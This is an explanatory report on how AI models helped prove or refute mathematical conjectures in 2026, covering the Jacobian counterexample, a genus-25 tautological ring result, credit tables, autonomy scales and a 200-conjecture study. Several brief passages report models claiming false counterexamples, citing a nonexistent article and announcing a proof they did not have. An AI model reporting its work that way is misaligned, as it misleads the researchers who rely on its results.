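With two marked points on a curve of genus 2, the exponents add up to 3 · 2 − 3 + 2 = 5. A formula of Robbert Dijkgraaf packs all the two-point integrals into one series. Its genus-2 part is

(x³ + y³)²/(1152(x + y)) + xy(x³ + y³)/288 + x²y²(x + y)/240,

and D(a, b) is the coefficient of xᵃyᵇ. The first term expands to (x⁵ − x⁴y + x³y² + x²y³ − xy⁴ + y⁵)/1152, and the coefficients are then easy to read off.

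| Exponents | Calculation | Value | In units of 1/5760 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | 1/1152 | 1/1152 | 5 |
| (4, 1) | −1/1152 + 1/288 | 1/384 | 15 |
| (3, 2) | 1/1152 + 1/240 | 29/5760 | 29 |

The values rise as the exponents even out. The smallest is 1/1152, which agrees with the general formula because 24² · 2! = 1152. The whole sequence is 5, 15, 29, 29, 15, 5 in units of 1/5760. It is log-concave because 15² = 225 is more than 5 · 29 = 145, and 29² = 841 is more than 15 · 29 = 435. Schmitt also used software to confirm the theorem for every genus up to 11 with up to 11 marked points.

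### Which model did what

Schmitt came to the question at a hackathon, while looking for a toy problem to try OpenEvolve on, a program that improves candidate solutions by repeatedly varying and selecting them. During the setup, Claude wrote that spreading out the exponents seemed to give larger values in genus 0, and the evolutionary search soon converged on balanced exponents. Colleagues told Schmitt that the general statement was open as far as they knew. Schmitt then submitted it to IMProofBench, which tests models on research-level proofs and lets them use mathematical software.

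| Part of the work | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Spotting the pattern in genus 0 | Claude Opus 4.5, in Claude Code |
| Stating the conjecture about the maximum | Schmitt |
| Proving the maximum | GPT-5 |
| Proving the minimum | Gemini 3 Pro |
| Writing the geometric half of the second proof | Schmitt |
| Proving the combinatorial half in Lean | Claude Opus 4.5, with advice from GPT-5.2 |

No one helped GPT-5 during its evaluation. Several runs of o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro reached the same proof strategy, but other models did badly. Some proved only the genus-0 case, some claimed false counterexamples, and at least one cited a 2018 journal article that does not exist. The newer GPT-5.1 failed in its only run. Schmitt had to correct a wrong formula for genus 0 in a side remark of the successful answer.

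The Lean work took about a day. Schmitt had never used Lean and did not edit any of the code. The formal proof shows that any positive, symmetric and log-concave function is largest at balanced exponents and smallest at concentrated ones. It does not show that descendant integrals have these three properties, because Lean's library lacked most of the geometry the proof would need. A reader still has to check the geometric half by hand.

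Schmitt calls the theorem a "neat little result" on the borderline of what merits publication. The question was natural but differed from what specialists in this area usually ask, and the proof needs only a few basic facts about ψ classes.

Schmitt's account doesn't show how often one system would succeed in repeated attempts at the same problem. *Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over ℝ with GPT-5.5 Pro* (Huang, 2026) tests this on a harder problem from another field. Erdős and Szemerédi had conjectured that any set of n real numbers has close to n² distinct pairwise sums or close to n² distinct pairwise products. For example, the numbers from 1 to n have few sums but many products, and powers of 2 have the reverse. People disproved the conjecture in 2026, inspired by OpenAI's work on unit distances.

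Huang then built a simple three-stage agent on GPT-5.5 Pro that proposes a plan, writes a proof and reviews it, using prompts with nothing specific to the problem. The agent produced a correct disproof in seven of eight independent trials, and in the eighth it reported a gap that it could not close. Trials used about 132,000 reasoning tokens on average. The seven proofs differ, with some resembling constructions in the literature and others taking another approach. With only eight trials, the results are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 47% to nearly 100%. Huang also picked a problem that people had just shown to be solvable, and an agent working on an open conjecture has no such assurance.

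### A fifteen-year-old question about monomials

The main geometry result from AlphaProof Nexus, the Google DeepMind system that works in Lean, also concerned log-concavity. In May 2026 Tsoukalas and colleagues reported testing the system on eight algebraic geometry problems, ranging from textbook-style exercises to research questions. Four were open, and the system solved two of them, one of which had been a well-known question for about fifteen years.

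The question concerns pure O-sequences. Each sequence is built from a few monomials of the same degree, and gives the number of monomials in each degree that divide at least one of them. For x²y and z³, the divisors are 1 in degree 0; x, y and z in degree 1; x², xy and z² in degree 2; and x²y and z³ in degree 3, so the sequence is 1, 3, 3, 2. Geometers care about these sequences because they are the Hilbert functions of certain rings, which measure a ring's size degree by degree.

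The example is log-concave, since 3² is at least 1 · 3 and at least 3 · 2. Many other pure O-sequences are not, so each family needs its own proof. The main open case was three variables and two starting monomials, as in the example. The system proved that every such sequence is log-concave by rewriting the Hilbert function in a more convenient form and then working through a long list of cases.

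The statement is fairly simple to write in Lean, because the question reduces to counting monomials and doesn't require schemes or moduli spaces. Lean could therefore check the entire result, whereas in Schmitt's case it checked only the combinatorial half. Two successes on four open problems are weak evidence of a general success rate, especially because the team had selected the problems.

Rethlas has had similar success on the algebraic side of the subject. Liu credits it with results on eight problems from a 2014 collection of open questions in commutative ring theory. It has also produced results on questions Erman and Sam posed in Boij–Söderberg theory, which studies numerical patterns in the relations between polynomials.

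### A missing formula and a calculation

An agent can also help a geometer by supplying one step of a larger argument. Dawei Chen and Quentin Gendron's argument in algebraic geometry depended on a formula from number theory that they could not prove, so they presented their result as a conjecture. It became a theorem in early 2026, according to Briefly's summary of *A New AI Math Startup Just Cracked 4 Previously Unsolved Problems*. Chen had prompted ChatGPT extensively without success, then happened to meet Ken Ono, a mathematician who had joined the start-up Axiom. The next morning, Ono presented a proof from the company's system, AxiomProver.

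The proof connects the formula to a numerical phenomenon that mathematicians first studied in the 19th century. AxiomProver verified the proof itself, and Chen worked with Axiom to write it up. The agent contributed the number theory, while Chen and Gendron supplied the geometric argument that relied on it. Part of the difference between AxiomProver's and ChatGPT's results may come from how the systems were used rather than how capable they are, because Chen was using ChatGPT as an ordinary customer, while Axiom was running its own system.

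Aletheia, Google DeepMind's natural-language agent, produced a whole paper, which Ju and colleagues cite as Tony Feng's *Eigenweights for Arithmetic Hirzebruch Proportionality* (January 2026). Hirzebruch proportionality is a principle from the 1950s that certain numerical invariants of a complicated space are proportional to those of a simpler one. Eigenweights are constants in a version of this principle for arithmetic geometry, which applies geometric methods to number theory. Aletheia's task was to calculate these constants, not to prove an existing conjecture.

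Liu lists the paper as the agent's work without human intervention. Feng is best placed to say how much help the agent received, but is also one of its developers and the first author of the paper that introduced Aletheia. A person also had to know that these constants were worth calculating.

### The Jacobian counterexample

The Jacobian conjecture was 87 years old when Claude Fable 5 refuted it, so it is here for contrast with the recent conjectures above. Alpöge announced the counterexample on 19 July 2026. It is easiest to check with two abbreviations, u = 1 + xy and g = 2 − 3xy − x²z. The map then sends (x, y, z) to

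( (u + u² − gu³)/x², (2 + 4u − 3gu²)/x, gx ).

Multiplying out cancels the divisions by x and leaves polynomials of degrees 7, 6 and 4. When x = 0, they equal z + 4y², y and 0.

To find the determinant where x is not zero, split the map into two steps and multiply their determinants. The first step takes (x, y, z) to (x, u, g). It has determinant −x³, because u changes with y at the rate x, g changes with z at the rate −x², and neither x nor u depends on z. The second step takes (x, u, g) to the output. Expanding its determinant along the row for gx gives two terms,

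(2 + 3gu² + 2gu³ − 3g²u⁴)/x³ and (−3gu² − 2gu³ + 3g²u⁴)/x³,

which add up to 2/x³. The product of the two determinants is −2. Since the full determinant is a polynomial, it must also equal −2 where x = 0.

The map sends three points to (−1/4, 0, 0). For (0, 0, −1/4), this follows from the reduced polynomials. At (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), u is −1/2 and g is 0, so the first component is −1/2 + 1/4 = −1/4 and the other two are zero. The map therefore has no inverse, and the conjecture is false in three dimensions. Adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged gives a counterexample in every higher dimension.

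Terence Tao explained these seemingly coincidental formulas two days later in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog, What's new. Multiplying a linear polynomial L = as + bt by a quadratic polynomial Q = cs² + dst + et² gives a cubic. If L and Q have no root in common, a small change to both moves their roots only slightly, so it remains clear which root of the cubic came from L. With the scale of L fixed, two nearby pairs therefore can't have the same product. But a typical cubic has three linear factors, any of which could be L, so three pairs that are far apart have the same product.

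The pairs (L, Q) have five coefficients. Tao imposes two conditions, one of which rules out common roots and fixes the scale, while the other sets the coefficient of s²t in the product to 1. What remains is three-dimensional, and Tao shows that polynomial changes of variable turn it into ordinary three-dimensional space. He calls this step a miracle for which he has no fully satisfactory geometric explanation. In this picture the point (−1/4, 0, 0) stands for the cubic

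s²t − t³/4 = t(s − t/2)(s + t/2),

and its three preimages come from taking each of the three factors as L.

A blind search would have been unlikely to find the map, because by Tao's count the determinant of a map of this degree could have 1,299 non-constant terms, all of which have to vanish. Little has been published about how Claude found it. Alpöge's announcement said only that the model had been "working during the world cup final". Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* noted soon afterwards that neither the prompt nor the model's output was public. Anthropic added in August that the prompt had included encouragement similar to Sumner's. Without the full record, nobody outside the company can say how many turns the work took or whether Alpöge contributed any of the mathematics.

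The counterexample can be checked without such a record. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) verified it on 20 July in Isabelle, a proof assistant similar to Lean. The same day, a mathematician named Gallagher published a construction that yields infinitely many more counterexamples. In *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, Gao (2026) later used Claude Fable 5 and Codex to help build new ones in four and five dimensions, and proved that they are not just the three-dimensional maps with extra coordinates.

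None of these constructions works in two dimensions, which Liu says is the case experts mostly care about. Moh had proved the two-dimensional conjecture for maps of degree at most 100, but the general case was still open when Gao revised the paper on 4 November 2026.

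## How much human guidance do harder results need?

In 2026 several mathematicians published substantial theorems they had proved with a language model, and their papers describe what the mathematicians and the model each contributed. Four of these papers concern algebraic geometry. People can help by choosing the problem, giving the model a strategy, encouraging it to continue, correcting its mistakes, checking the finished argument or writing the paper. Help with strategy matters most for judging what the model can do, because a good hint can remove most of the difficulty of a proof.

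### A hint about where to search

The moduli space of smooth curves of genus g has a sequence of classes κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on, with κᵢ in degree i. Sums and products of these classes make up the tautological ring. A relation is a polynomial in the κ classes that equals zero, and the full set of relations determines the ring.

In 1993 Carel Faber conjectured a test for finding them. The ring has no nonzero classes above degree g − 2 and is one-dimensional in degree g − 2, so the product of two classes whose degrees add up to g − 2 can be treated as a number. Faber conjectured that a class is zero if its product with every class of the complementary degree is zero. Algebraists call a ring with this property Gorenstein.

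The conjecture is true for every genus up to 23. In genus 24, it predicts 41 independent relations among the 77 products of κ classes in degree 12, but every known method produces only 40. In genus 25, one predicted relation is also missing in degree 12. Pixton (2026) proved in *The tautological ring of M₂₅ is not Gorenstein* that this relation does not exist. The polynomial P that Faber's test predicts to be zero is not zero, so the conjecture is false. The rival conjecture that the known relations are the only ones is therefore true in genus 25, but it remains open in genus 24 and in every genus from 26 on.

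The proof multiplies P by a class Q on the larger moduli space that includes pinched curves. P has degree 12 and Q has degree 60, which add up to the larger space's dimension of 72, so the product is a number. The proof must first extend P to the boundary, where the pinched curves are, but Q vanishes there, so every extension gives the same number. If P were zero, zero would be one of its extensions and the number would be zero. A nonzero number therefore proves that P is not zero.

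Detectors are a standard device, but there are too many classes of degree 60 to search. GPT-6 Astra proposed searching only the multiples of λ₂₅λ₂₃, where the λ classes come from the spaces of holomorphic differentials on the curves. This reduces the search to solving linear equations in 8,805 unknowns. Apart from some trivial ones, the solutions form a 34-dimensional space. Faber's test alone distinguishes 43 independent classes in degree 12, and adding the new detectors raises this to 44.

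Astra ran in Codex at its highest effort setting, within the weekly limit of a $100-a-month plan. Over several days, Pixton suggested various ways of looking at the problem. He thinks his most important contribution was probably suggesting genus 25, or genus 20 with one marked point, as places to look in addition to genus 24. Genus 24 is the first open case, but the method yields no useful detector there.

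An agent told to try each genus in turn might not have needed this hint. Astra's code later ran the same method up to genus 30 and also disproved the conjecture in genus 27 and 29, but not in 26, 28 or 30. Pixton describes no run without the hint, so it is unknown how much the hint helped. He wrote his own code for the proof from scratch, repeated the search and wrote the paper without AI.

### Drafts and a strategy

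A vector bundle attaches a vector space to every point of a variety. Its Chern characters ch₀, ch₁, ch₂ and so on measure its rank and how it twists. Bogomolov's inequality is ch₁² ≥ 2·ch₀·ch₂ for every semistable bundle on a surface. Roughly, a bundle is semistable if no part of it twists more, relative to its rank, than the whole bundle does.

In three dimensions there is also a ch₃. Arend Bayer, Emanuele Macrì and Yukinobu Toda proposed an upper bound for it in a 2014 paper. Their original statement had counterexamples, so mathematicians added a correction term and proved the new version for many kinds of threefold. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Bogomolov-Gieseker inequalities via Frobenius*, proved a stronger form for every smooth projective variety of dimension 3 or more over any field of characteristic 0, such as the complex numbers.

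One consequence of the new theorem is a limit on how complicated a curve inside a smooth quintic threefold can be. Such a threefold is the set of solutions of a degree-5 equation in four-dimensional projective space. The genus of a curve measures this complexity, and mathematicians and physicists expect it to be at most d²/10 + d/2 + 1 for a curve of degree d. The theorem gives a limit 3,300 higher. For a curve of degree 100, the expected limit is 1,051 and the proved one is 4,351, but the difference matters less as the degree grows.

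The proof starts from a weaker bound that holds for only some notions of stability. It then moves to number systems in which a prime p equals zero and pulls the bundle back along the map x → xᵖ. The pulled-back bundle may no longer be semistable, so the proof splits it into semistable pieces and applies the weaker bound to each. Comparing how fast the terms grow with p gives the stronger bound.

Li and colleagues had worked on the conjecture for years before they began using GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. The model used methods from earlier papers to find several new families of threefolds that satisfy the inequality. The researchers then gave GPT-6 Astra several of their drafts and a heuristic strategy. The strategy was to get an adjusted inequality from recent work on stability conditions, apply the map x → xᵖ, and control the pieces by imitating a method of Xiaotao Sun. After more prompting,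 Astra produced an inequality for all smooth projective threefolds. The researchers substantially simplified its argument and extended it to higher dimensions.

The published proof follows the strategy that the authors supplied, so Astra's main contribution was to make it work. This was still a large contribution. The authors believe that people could have found the proof without language models, but their impression is that it might have taken several more years. They also doubt that Astra would have succeeded without the recent theorems on the existence of stability conditions, some of which they had proved themselves.

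A second proof gives some evidence about which of these inputs were essential. OpenAI released a manuscript on 6 October 2026, about two weeks after Li and colleagues circulated a complete draft to experts, in which an internal model proves a weaker version of the result for threefolds. Li and colleagues found the manuscript hard to follow and had not been able to verify it. On a first reading, its method looked substantially different, using heat kernels and other tools from analysis, but it started from the same recent work on stability conditions.

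If that proof is correct, a model can reach the weaker theorem using a different strategy from the authors', though it too relied on the published theorems. It is hard to assess how much human guidance the model received because, as Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) note in *On mass-produced math*, OpenAI published prompts for only ten of the proofs in that release. They report that the results took an average of about three hours each of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computation, so the model probably did not need an enormous search.

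### From special cases to a general theorem

In three-dimensional space, a flag is a line through the origin together with a plane that contains it. In n + 1 dimensions, a complete flag has a subspace of every dimension from 1 to n, each inside the next. In *The motivic class of the space of genus 0 maps to the flag variety*, Bryan, Elek and colleagues (2026) studied flags that move as a point travels along a projective line, which is a line with a point at infinity added. Whole numbers d₁, …, dₙ, called degrees, measure how much each layer of the flag moves. The possible movements with given degrees and a given flag at infinity form a space.

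This space is usually complicated. The theorem is that when d₁ > d₂ > … > dₙ > 0, it has the same motivic class as a much simpler space, made of the invertible n × n matrices and some free coordinates. Cutting a space into pieces and reassembling them does not change its motivic class. Two spaces with the same motivic class have the same number of points over every finite field (a number system with finitely many elements).

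For n = 1, a flag is a line through the origin in the plane, and the movements of degree 1 are the maps x → ax + b with a ≠ 0. Over a field with q elements there are (q − 1)q of them, which agrees with the theorem. For n = 2, with degrees 3 and 2 over the field with two elements, the line can move in 48 ways. For each of these, the plane can move in 8 ways, so there are 384 movements in all. Surprisingly, the second number is always 8, even though the space of choices for the plane can have different shapes for different movements of the line.

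Three of the authors had conjectured the general count from numerical evidence. They gave the conjecture to Gemini Deep Think and to FullProof, a system built on Gemini by another author, George Salafatinos. Neither system had internet access. The prompts began with small cases and led up to the full problem. The systems solved some small cases, including every case with n = 2 and increasing degrees. But neither proved the general count without further help, even when the prompt included correct solutions to the easier cases.

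The solutions for n = 2 contained the key observation that the number of choices for the plane doesn't depend on how the line moves. The authors saw how to extend this to any number of layers and wrote new prompts based on that extension. In their published example, they first give the model a warm-up question, then ask how many ways there are to add a second layer to a given movement of the first, and finally ask for the full count. The second question calls for a single number, which is a hint that the answer is the same for every movement of the first layer.

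With this help, the systems proved the general count and then, when the authors asked for it, the stronger statement about motivic classes. The authors also asked whether the key step would still hold for the shapes of the spaces, up to continuous deformation, and the systems found a counterexample. The authors wrote the published proof themselves, and parts of it resemble the systems' arguments only in outline.

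Gemini found the crucial step in a small case, and people recognised that it was crucial. The blog post *Paper Analysis*, by an AI researcher who had studied algebraic geometry, points out that the paper leaves open whether the model could have recognised this itself after many attempts. The paper also doesn't record how many attempts each step took, and the authors say only that they tried a significant number of different prompts.

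### A strategy from the author and details from the model

On an elliptic curve drawn as a smooth cubic in the plane, one can add points by the rule that three points on a line add up to zero. If P is a point on the curve and nP is the first of its multiples P, 2P, 3P and so on to equal zero, then three different multiples aP, bP and cP lie on a line exactly when a + b + c is divisible by n.

Lev Borisov and Xavier Roulleau proved a converse over the complex numbers. If n is at least 10, any n points in the plane with exactly this pattern of lines come from an elliptic curve in this way, or from a cubic that crosses itself. *Elliptic matroids and modular curves* (Baker, 2026) extends this to every field whose characteristic does not divide n, using elementary geometry instead of complex analysis. The elliptic matroid in the title is the abstract pattern of lines. The second part of the paper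 proves that the space of such patterns and the moduli space of cubics with a point of order n are isomorphic as schemes.

A theorem of Barry Mazur implies that no elliptic curve over the rational numbers has a rational point of order n when n is a prime of at least 11. Baker's result shows that this is equivalent to saying that no n points with rational coordinates have the required pattern of lines.

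Baker worked with GPT-5.5 Pro but devised the basic strategy for the first part himself, after studying Borisov and Roulleau's paper and one by Ben Green and Terence Tao. The proof finds a cubic through ten of the points and then shows that it must also pass through the others. For this step, GPT-5.5 contributed a 3 × 3 grid of labels in which every row and column adds up to a multiple of n.

For n = 12, one such grid has rows (0, 1, 11), (2, 3, 7) and (10, 8, 6). The three points in each row lie on a line, as do the three points in each column. By a theorem of Chasles, a cubic through any eight of these nine points also passes through the ninth. Applying the theorem along a chain of suitable grids shows that the cubic passes through all n points.

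For the second part, Baker proposed testing the correspondence over Artinian rings, which are small number systems that can record infinitesimal changes. GPT-5.5 worked out the technical arguments almost entirely by itself and drafted most of the text. Baker revised the drafts and checked them line by line, and Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Pro did some proofreading. He describes the whole project as a collaboration with ChatGPT. The model had more freedom in this more technical part, perhaps because Baker's plan gave a general method and left the individual steps open.

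### Encouragement without a strategy

Claude needed much less mathematical input to improve a bound for the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, since Sumner, a non-mathematician, mostly sent encouragement. Claude's subagents ran 2,400 shell commands and tested their ideas numerically against known zeros. They also refereed one another's arguments, downloaded 54 papers to check whether the result was already known, and proved it again from scratch. Claude then offered to write a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it.

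The subagents therefore did some of the correcting and checking that people did in the geometry papers. Anthropic suggests that Claude's initial doubt may have come from learning in training that open problems are hard and that AI models are limited, which would explain why encouragement helped. But Sumner's second request also led to a much longer run than the first, so it might have succeeded without encouragement.

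In July 2026, OpenAI proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a graph theory problem posed in the 1970s, by combining encouragement with detailed instructions. A bridge is a link whose removal would disconnect some part of a network. The conjecture is that every network without a bridge has a collection of loops that together use each link exactly twice. In the network formed by a cube's edges, the outlines of the six faces are such a collection.

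In *Prompt used for “A proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture”*, OpenAI told GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to assume that a complete proof exists and to use up to 64 agents at once. The agents were to start with very different approaches, and most were not to know which approach was currently the favourite. The main agent had to keep a register of approaches and, if one stalled at a lemma as hard as the conjecture itself, mark it as blocked until a new mechanism was proposed. The prompt also ruled out searching the web for a solution.

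The prompt required the model to spend at least eight hours on the problem "before even thinking of returning or giving up". It needed just under an hour, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland, quoted in Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, thinks most of the prompt served to make the model put in the necessary effort.

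The prompt contains no proof strategy, but it does contain some mathematical knowledge in its list of errors to look for, such as loops that repeat a link unnoticed and arguments that assume an equivalent form of the conjecture. Someone who knew how earlier proofs had failed could write such a list more easily than Sumner could. The prompt also sets a proof as the goal, though nobody knew at the time that the conjecture was true. If it had been false, the prompt would not have allowed a counterexample as an answer.

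Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic published a controlled comparison, so the effect of the encouragement remains uncertain. Researchers could test it with a small experiment, giving several copies of a model the same problem and computing budget but encouraging only half of them.

### Autonomy levels and interaction cards

These cases show why a label such as "AI-assisted" gives little information about how much people guided the work. Feng and colleagues proposed a three-level scale of autonomy, modelled on the levels for self-driving cars.

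- Level H is primarily human work, in which the AI does auxiliary tasks such as literature searches or routine proofs that the authors could have supplied.
- Level C is a collaboration in which both sides contribute something essential.
- Level A is essentially autonomous work, in which the AI produces the core mathematics without essential human intervention.

A second scale, from 0 to 4, rates the significance of the result. Level 2 covers almost anything publishable in a good research journal, level 3 is for major advances of the kind published in the top five journals, and level 4 is for landmark breakthroughs. Feng and colleagues rate Aletheia's paper on eigenweights as A2. In March 2026, they rated none of their own results at level 3 or above.

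All four geometry results are probably level C. Baker gave his model a strategy, as Li and colleagues did, and the models supplied essential parts of the proofs. The work on flags fits level C better than level H because Gemini proved the general theorem after the hint. On their own, the small cases might count only as inspiration, which Feng and colleagues would place at level H. Pixton's result is the closest to level A, because the model proposed the main idea and carried it out. It would belong there if his hint about genus 25 was not essential.

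All four look to be at least level 2 in significance. Feng and colleagues insist that only specialists in the relevant area can apply this scale, so such specialists would have to judge whether any of the four is a major advance.

The zeta-function bound and the cycle double cover proof fit level A, provided that encouragement does not count as essential intervention, which the definition leaves unclear. Sumner's messages contained no mathematics, but if the model would have given up without them, they were essential to getting a result.

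For more detail, Feng and colleagues propose a Human-AI Interaction Card, which lists the main steps in order and who took each one. The eigenweights paper has a short card: a person asked for the constants in one family of groups, Aletheia answered correctly, and they repeated this for two more families. In a project on independent sets, Aletheia supplied an outline with the crucial ideas, and people worked out the details and found simpler proofs. The table below arranges the four geometry results in a similar way.

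| Result | People's first input | The model's contribution | People's later work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genus 25 (Pixton) | Several days of suggestions, including where to search | The family of detectors and the first search | Wrote new code to check the search; wrote the paper |
| Inequality (Li and colleagues) | Drafts, a strategy and further prompts | A proof for threefolds | Simplified the proof and extended it to higher dimensions |
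| Moving flags (Bryan and colleagues) | A conjecture and a series of easier cases | The key step in a small case, then the general proof | Generalised the key step between the two; wrote their own proof |
| Elliptic matroids (Baker) | A strategy for each part | The grids and nearly all the technical work in the second part | Revised the drafts and checked every line |

People chose the problem in every row, and none of the authors mentions encouragement. They also say little about correcting the models. They may not have needed to correct much, but a short summary of a successful project usually leaves out the failed attempts. Other projects clearly involved correction. For example, Schmitt had to fix a formula in GPT-5's solution, and the agents working on the Manin constant at first announced a proof that they did not have.

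The authors' accounts may be biased in other ways. Feng and colleagues warn that mathematicians have an incentive to exaggerate the AI's contribution because it brings publicity. Authors who want credit for their ideas have the opposite incentive. To let readers judge, Feng and colleagues suggest that papers at level C or A should at least publish the prompts and outputs that contain the essential new insights. Bryan and colleagues partly do this, reproducing three prompts and a solution by FullProof. The other three AI-use statements describe the exchanges without reproducing them.

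### Three reasons to discount the results

A sceptic can discount a reported AI theorem for three reasons. The model may only have written code to enumerate cases or improve a bound. An expert may have guided it so closely that the proof was not really the model's own work. Or the result may not have been new.

The objection about enumeration has some force for Pixton's result, because the proof depends on a large computer search. But the search was possible only after Astra had proposed a family of detectors small enough to handle. The other three theorems cover infinitely many cases with general arguments. For the moving flags, the human authors had used a computer to calculate examples before they involved the AI, and Baker's proof for fields needs no computer calculations. The zeta-function result improves a bound, but through theoretical arguments. The cycle double cover prompt explicitly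 ruled out answers that only check networks up to some fixed size.

Expert guidance is a much stronger objection, because in all four geometry projects an expert gave the model ideas that may have been necessary. It is strongest for the inequality, where the authors' strategy contained the main steps of the final proof. It is weaker for the moving flags, where the key step first appeared in the model's own work, and weaker still for Pixton's theorem.

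However, the model may not have needed the guidance people gave it. Experts naturally share a promising idea instead of waiting to see whether the model finds it. For the Manin constant, people heavily guided the first successful attempt, but a later run reached essentially the same proof from the statement alone. None of the four geometry papers describes a comparable rerun. A good experiment would remove one hint at a time and run the model several times under each condition.

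The reported cases also do not show that harder problems always need more guidance. The cycle double cover conjecture had been open for about 50 years, and OpenAI's prompt contained no proof strategy. The count of moving flags was a new conjecture, yet the models needed a hint. These projects used different models in different months, so they do not isolate the effect of difficulty. A problem's age may be a poor measure of its difficulty. Sutherland suggests that experts and students spend less time on problems with a reputation for being hard, which leaves some easy solutions undiscovered.

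Experts can also steer a project by choosing which attempts to pursue. Three of the papers Aletheia contributed to grew out of unexpected successes in a broader test on research problems. Aletheia made no progress by itself on most of the problems in that test. Feng and colleagues say that successes are rare and that an instinct for what the model can do may be important for finding them. Readers cannot tell from a paper about one success how much this selection contributed.

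All four geometry papers prove new theorems, but many of the ideas behind them were old. Specialists in stability conditions had discussed using the map x → xᵖ for more than a decade. Baker's theorem extends a known result, and its method draws on work by Green and Tao. Pixton disproved a conjecture that specialists already had reason to doubt, because two closely related conjectures had failed and nobody could find the missing relations. The theorem about moving flags generalises techniques from earlier papers on similar spaces.

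Human mathematicians also build on old ideas, so this does not make the theorems less new. But the model's own originality is harder to judge, because it may reproduce an argument from its training data without citing the source. Feng and colleagues call this "subconscious plagiarism". Bryan and colleagues compared the models' proofs with the related work they knew and did not find them especially close. They conclude that Gemini combined, generalised and added to existing techniques.

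The cycle double cover proof raises the same question. Scientific American reported that it contains few new ideas and mostly extends methods already tried. The mathematician Thomas Bloom praised the proof but, The Decoder reported, criticised its lack of citations, which would have shown where those methods came from.

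## How often do models settle conjectures drawn at random from recent papers?

The theorems in the last two sections cannot give a success rate, because people chose most of the problems and mostly published the attempts that worked. In October 2026, Jenne and colleagues drew 200 conjectures at random from recent papers and reported every outcome. OpenAI's models produced a proof or a counterexample for 125 (62.5%). Experts did not check these answers, and some refute a statement that is probably not what its authors meant.

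### From preprints to a sample of 200

The conjectures come from OpenConjecture, a public dataset that grows every week. A program scans new mathematics papers on arXiv, the website where mathematicians post preprints, and extracts each block of text marked as a conjecture. It probably misses open questions that authors pose in ordinary sentences.

Many of the extracted statements are not open problems. A paper may state a conjecture and then prove it, or mention a famous one as background. Jenne and colleagues therefore used a small model, GPT-5 Mini, to check whether each conjecture was being posed as an open problem, based on its text and the 20 lines before and after it. They then removed papers not listed primarily under mathematics. They also repeated the check for open problems with a stronger model, GPT-5.4, because a similar dataset's creators had reviewed a small number of its questions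 and found that 30% might be answerable from earlier work.

| Step | Conjectures left |
|---|---|
| Extracted by 21 June 2026 | 3,738 |
| Judged open by GPT-5 Mini | 3,030 |
| From papers listed mainly under mathematics | 2,261 |
| Judged open by GPT-5.4 | 1,924 |

The experiment used 200 papers drawn at random from those that still had at least one conjecture, and one conjecture drawn at random from each. Most papers in the dataset contain only one or two conjectures, but nine contain 11 or more. Drawing papers first kept papers with many conjectures from dominating the sample, but it also made a paper's only conjecture ten times as likely to be chosen as any given conjecture in a paper with ten.

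### Three passes

In the first pass, GPT-5.6 Sol received the conjecture and the full paper and could search the web. Jenne and colleagues asked it for a "sustained attempt to prove or refute" the conjecture and a verdict of proof, counterexample or unresolved. They told it to read the conjecture in the spirit its authors intended, and warned that a claimed result with a gap was "far worse than an honest UNRESOLVED". The instructions were the same for every problem and gave no mathematical hints.

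Conjectures still unresolved went to GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, which received the first attempt and an extract of the relevant definitions and assumptions instead of the full paper. This second attempt had no web search, because some of the first answers had read more like literature reviews than attempts at the problem. In the median first attempt, the model called its search tool 18 times. GPT-5.6 Sol Pro was instructed to treat the earlier attempt as untrusted notes, find the smallest promising lemma still missing, and work on it directly. GPT-6 Astra Pro then tried the remaining conjectures, with access to both earlier attempts.

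| Pass | Conjectures tried | Counterexamples | Proofs | Share answered | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: GPT-5.6 Sol | 200 | 49 | 33 | 41% | $0.97 |
| 2: GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 118 | 15 | 11 | 22% | $0.41 |
| 3: GPT-6 Astra Pro | 92 | 6 | 11 | 18% | $1.71 |

In total, the models found 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs, and left 75 conjectures unresolved. Given the sample size, the same procedure applied to all the papers in the dataset would probably resolve between 55% and 69% of the conjectures it tried.

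The whole experiment cost about $400, or a little over $3 per answer, if the average cost in each pass was close to the median. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, since a few long runs can raise the average well above the median. The second pass was the cheapest because the model no longer had to read a whole paper and search results.

GPT-6 Astra Pro answered the smallest share, but it was given only conjectures that two earlier attempts had failed to settle. The stronger model, the notes, and the extra attempt may each have contributed to its 17 answers. The notes seem to have helped, because seven of its 11 proofs built on work from the earlier attempts. The other four took a new approach.

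The share of counterexamples also fell, from about 60% of the answers in each of the first two passes to six of 17 in the third. One likely reason is that models find simple counterexamples quickly, so the conjectures still open after two passes are more likely to be true or to have only complicated counterexamples.

The study gives little information about algebraic geometry. Jenne and colleagues chart the outcomes by subject but do not analyse algebraic geometry separately, and each subject has few conjectures. Seven subjects, including symplectic geometry and category theory, have only one each. If, for example, 20 of the 200 conjectures came from algebraic geometry and the models answered 12 of them, the true rate for the subject could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%.

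### Review by the same model

Jenne and colleagues checked each answer for correctness by giving it to a new instance of the model that had written it. They told this instance to distrust the argument, go back to the original definitions and recompute the decisive steps. If the answer was a proof, the instance also had to check that every cited theorem applied.

The reviewer accepted about 105 of the 125 answers (84%), including all 17 from the third pass and 80 to 85% of those from the first two. The other 20 or so are not necessarily wrong, because the reviewer could also return the verdict "inconclusive".

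The pass rate is probably higher than the share of correct answers, since two instances of the same model can make the same mistake. If, hypothetically, the reviewer passed every correct answer and half of the wrong ones, a pass rate of 84% would mean that only 68% of the answers (85 of the 125) were correct.

The reviewer can also be too strict, rejecting a sound proof of the intended conjecture because a degenerate case, such as an empty set, makes the literal wording false. Jenne and colleagues read the reviews for obvious problems of this kind but did not try to verify the mathematics.

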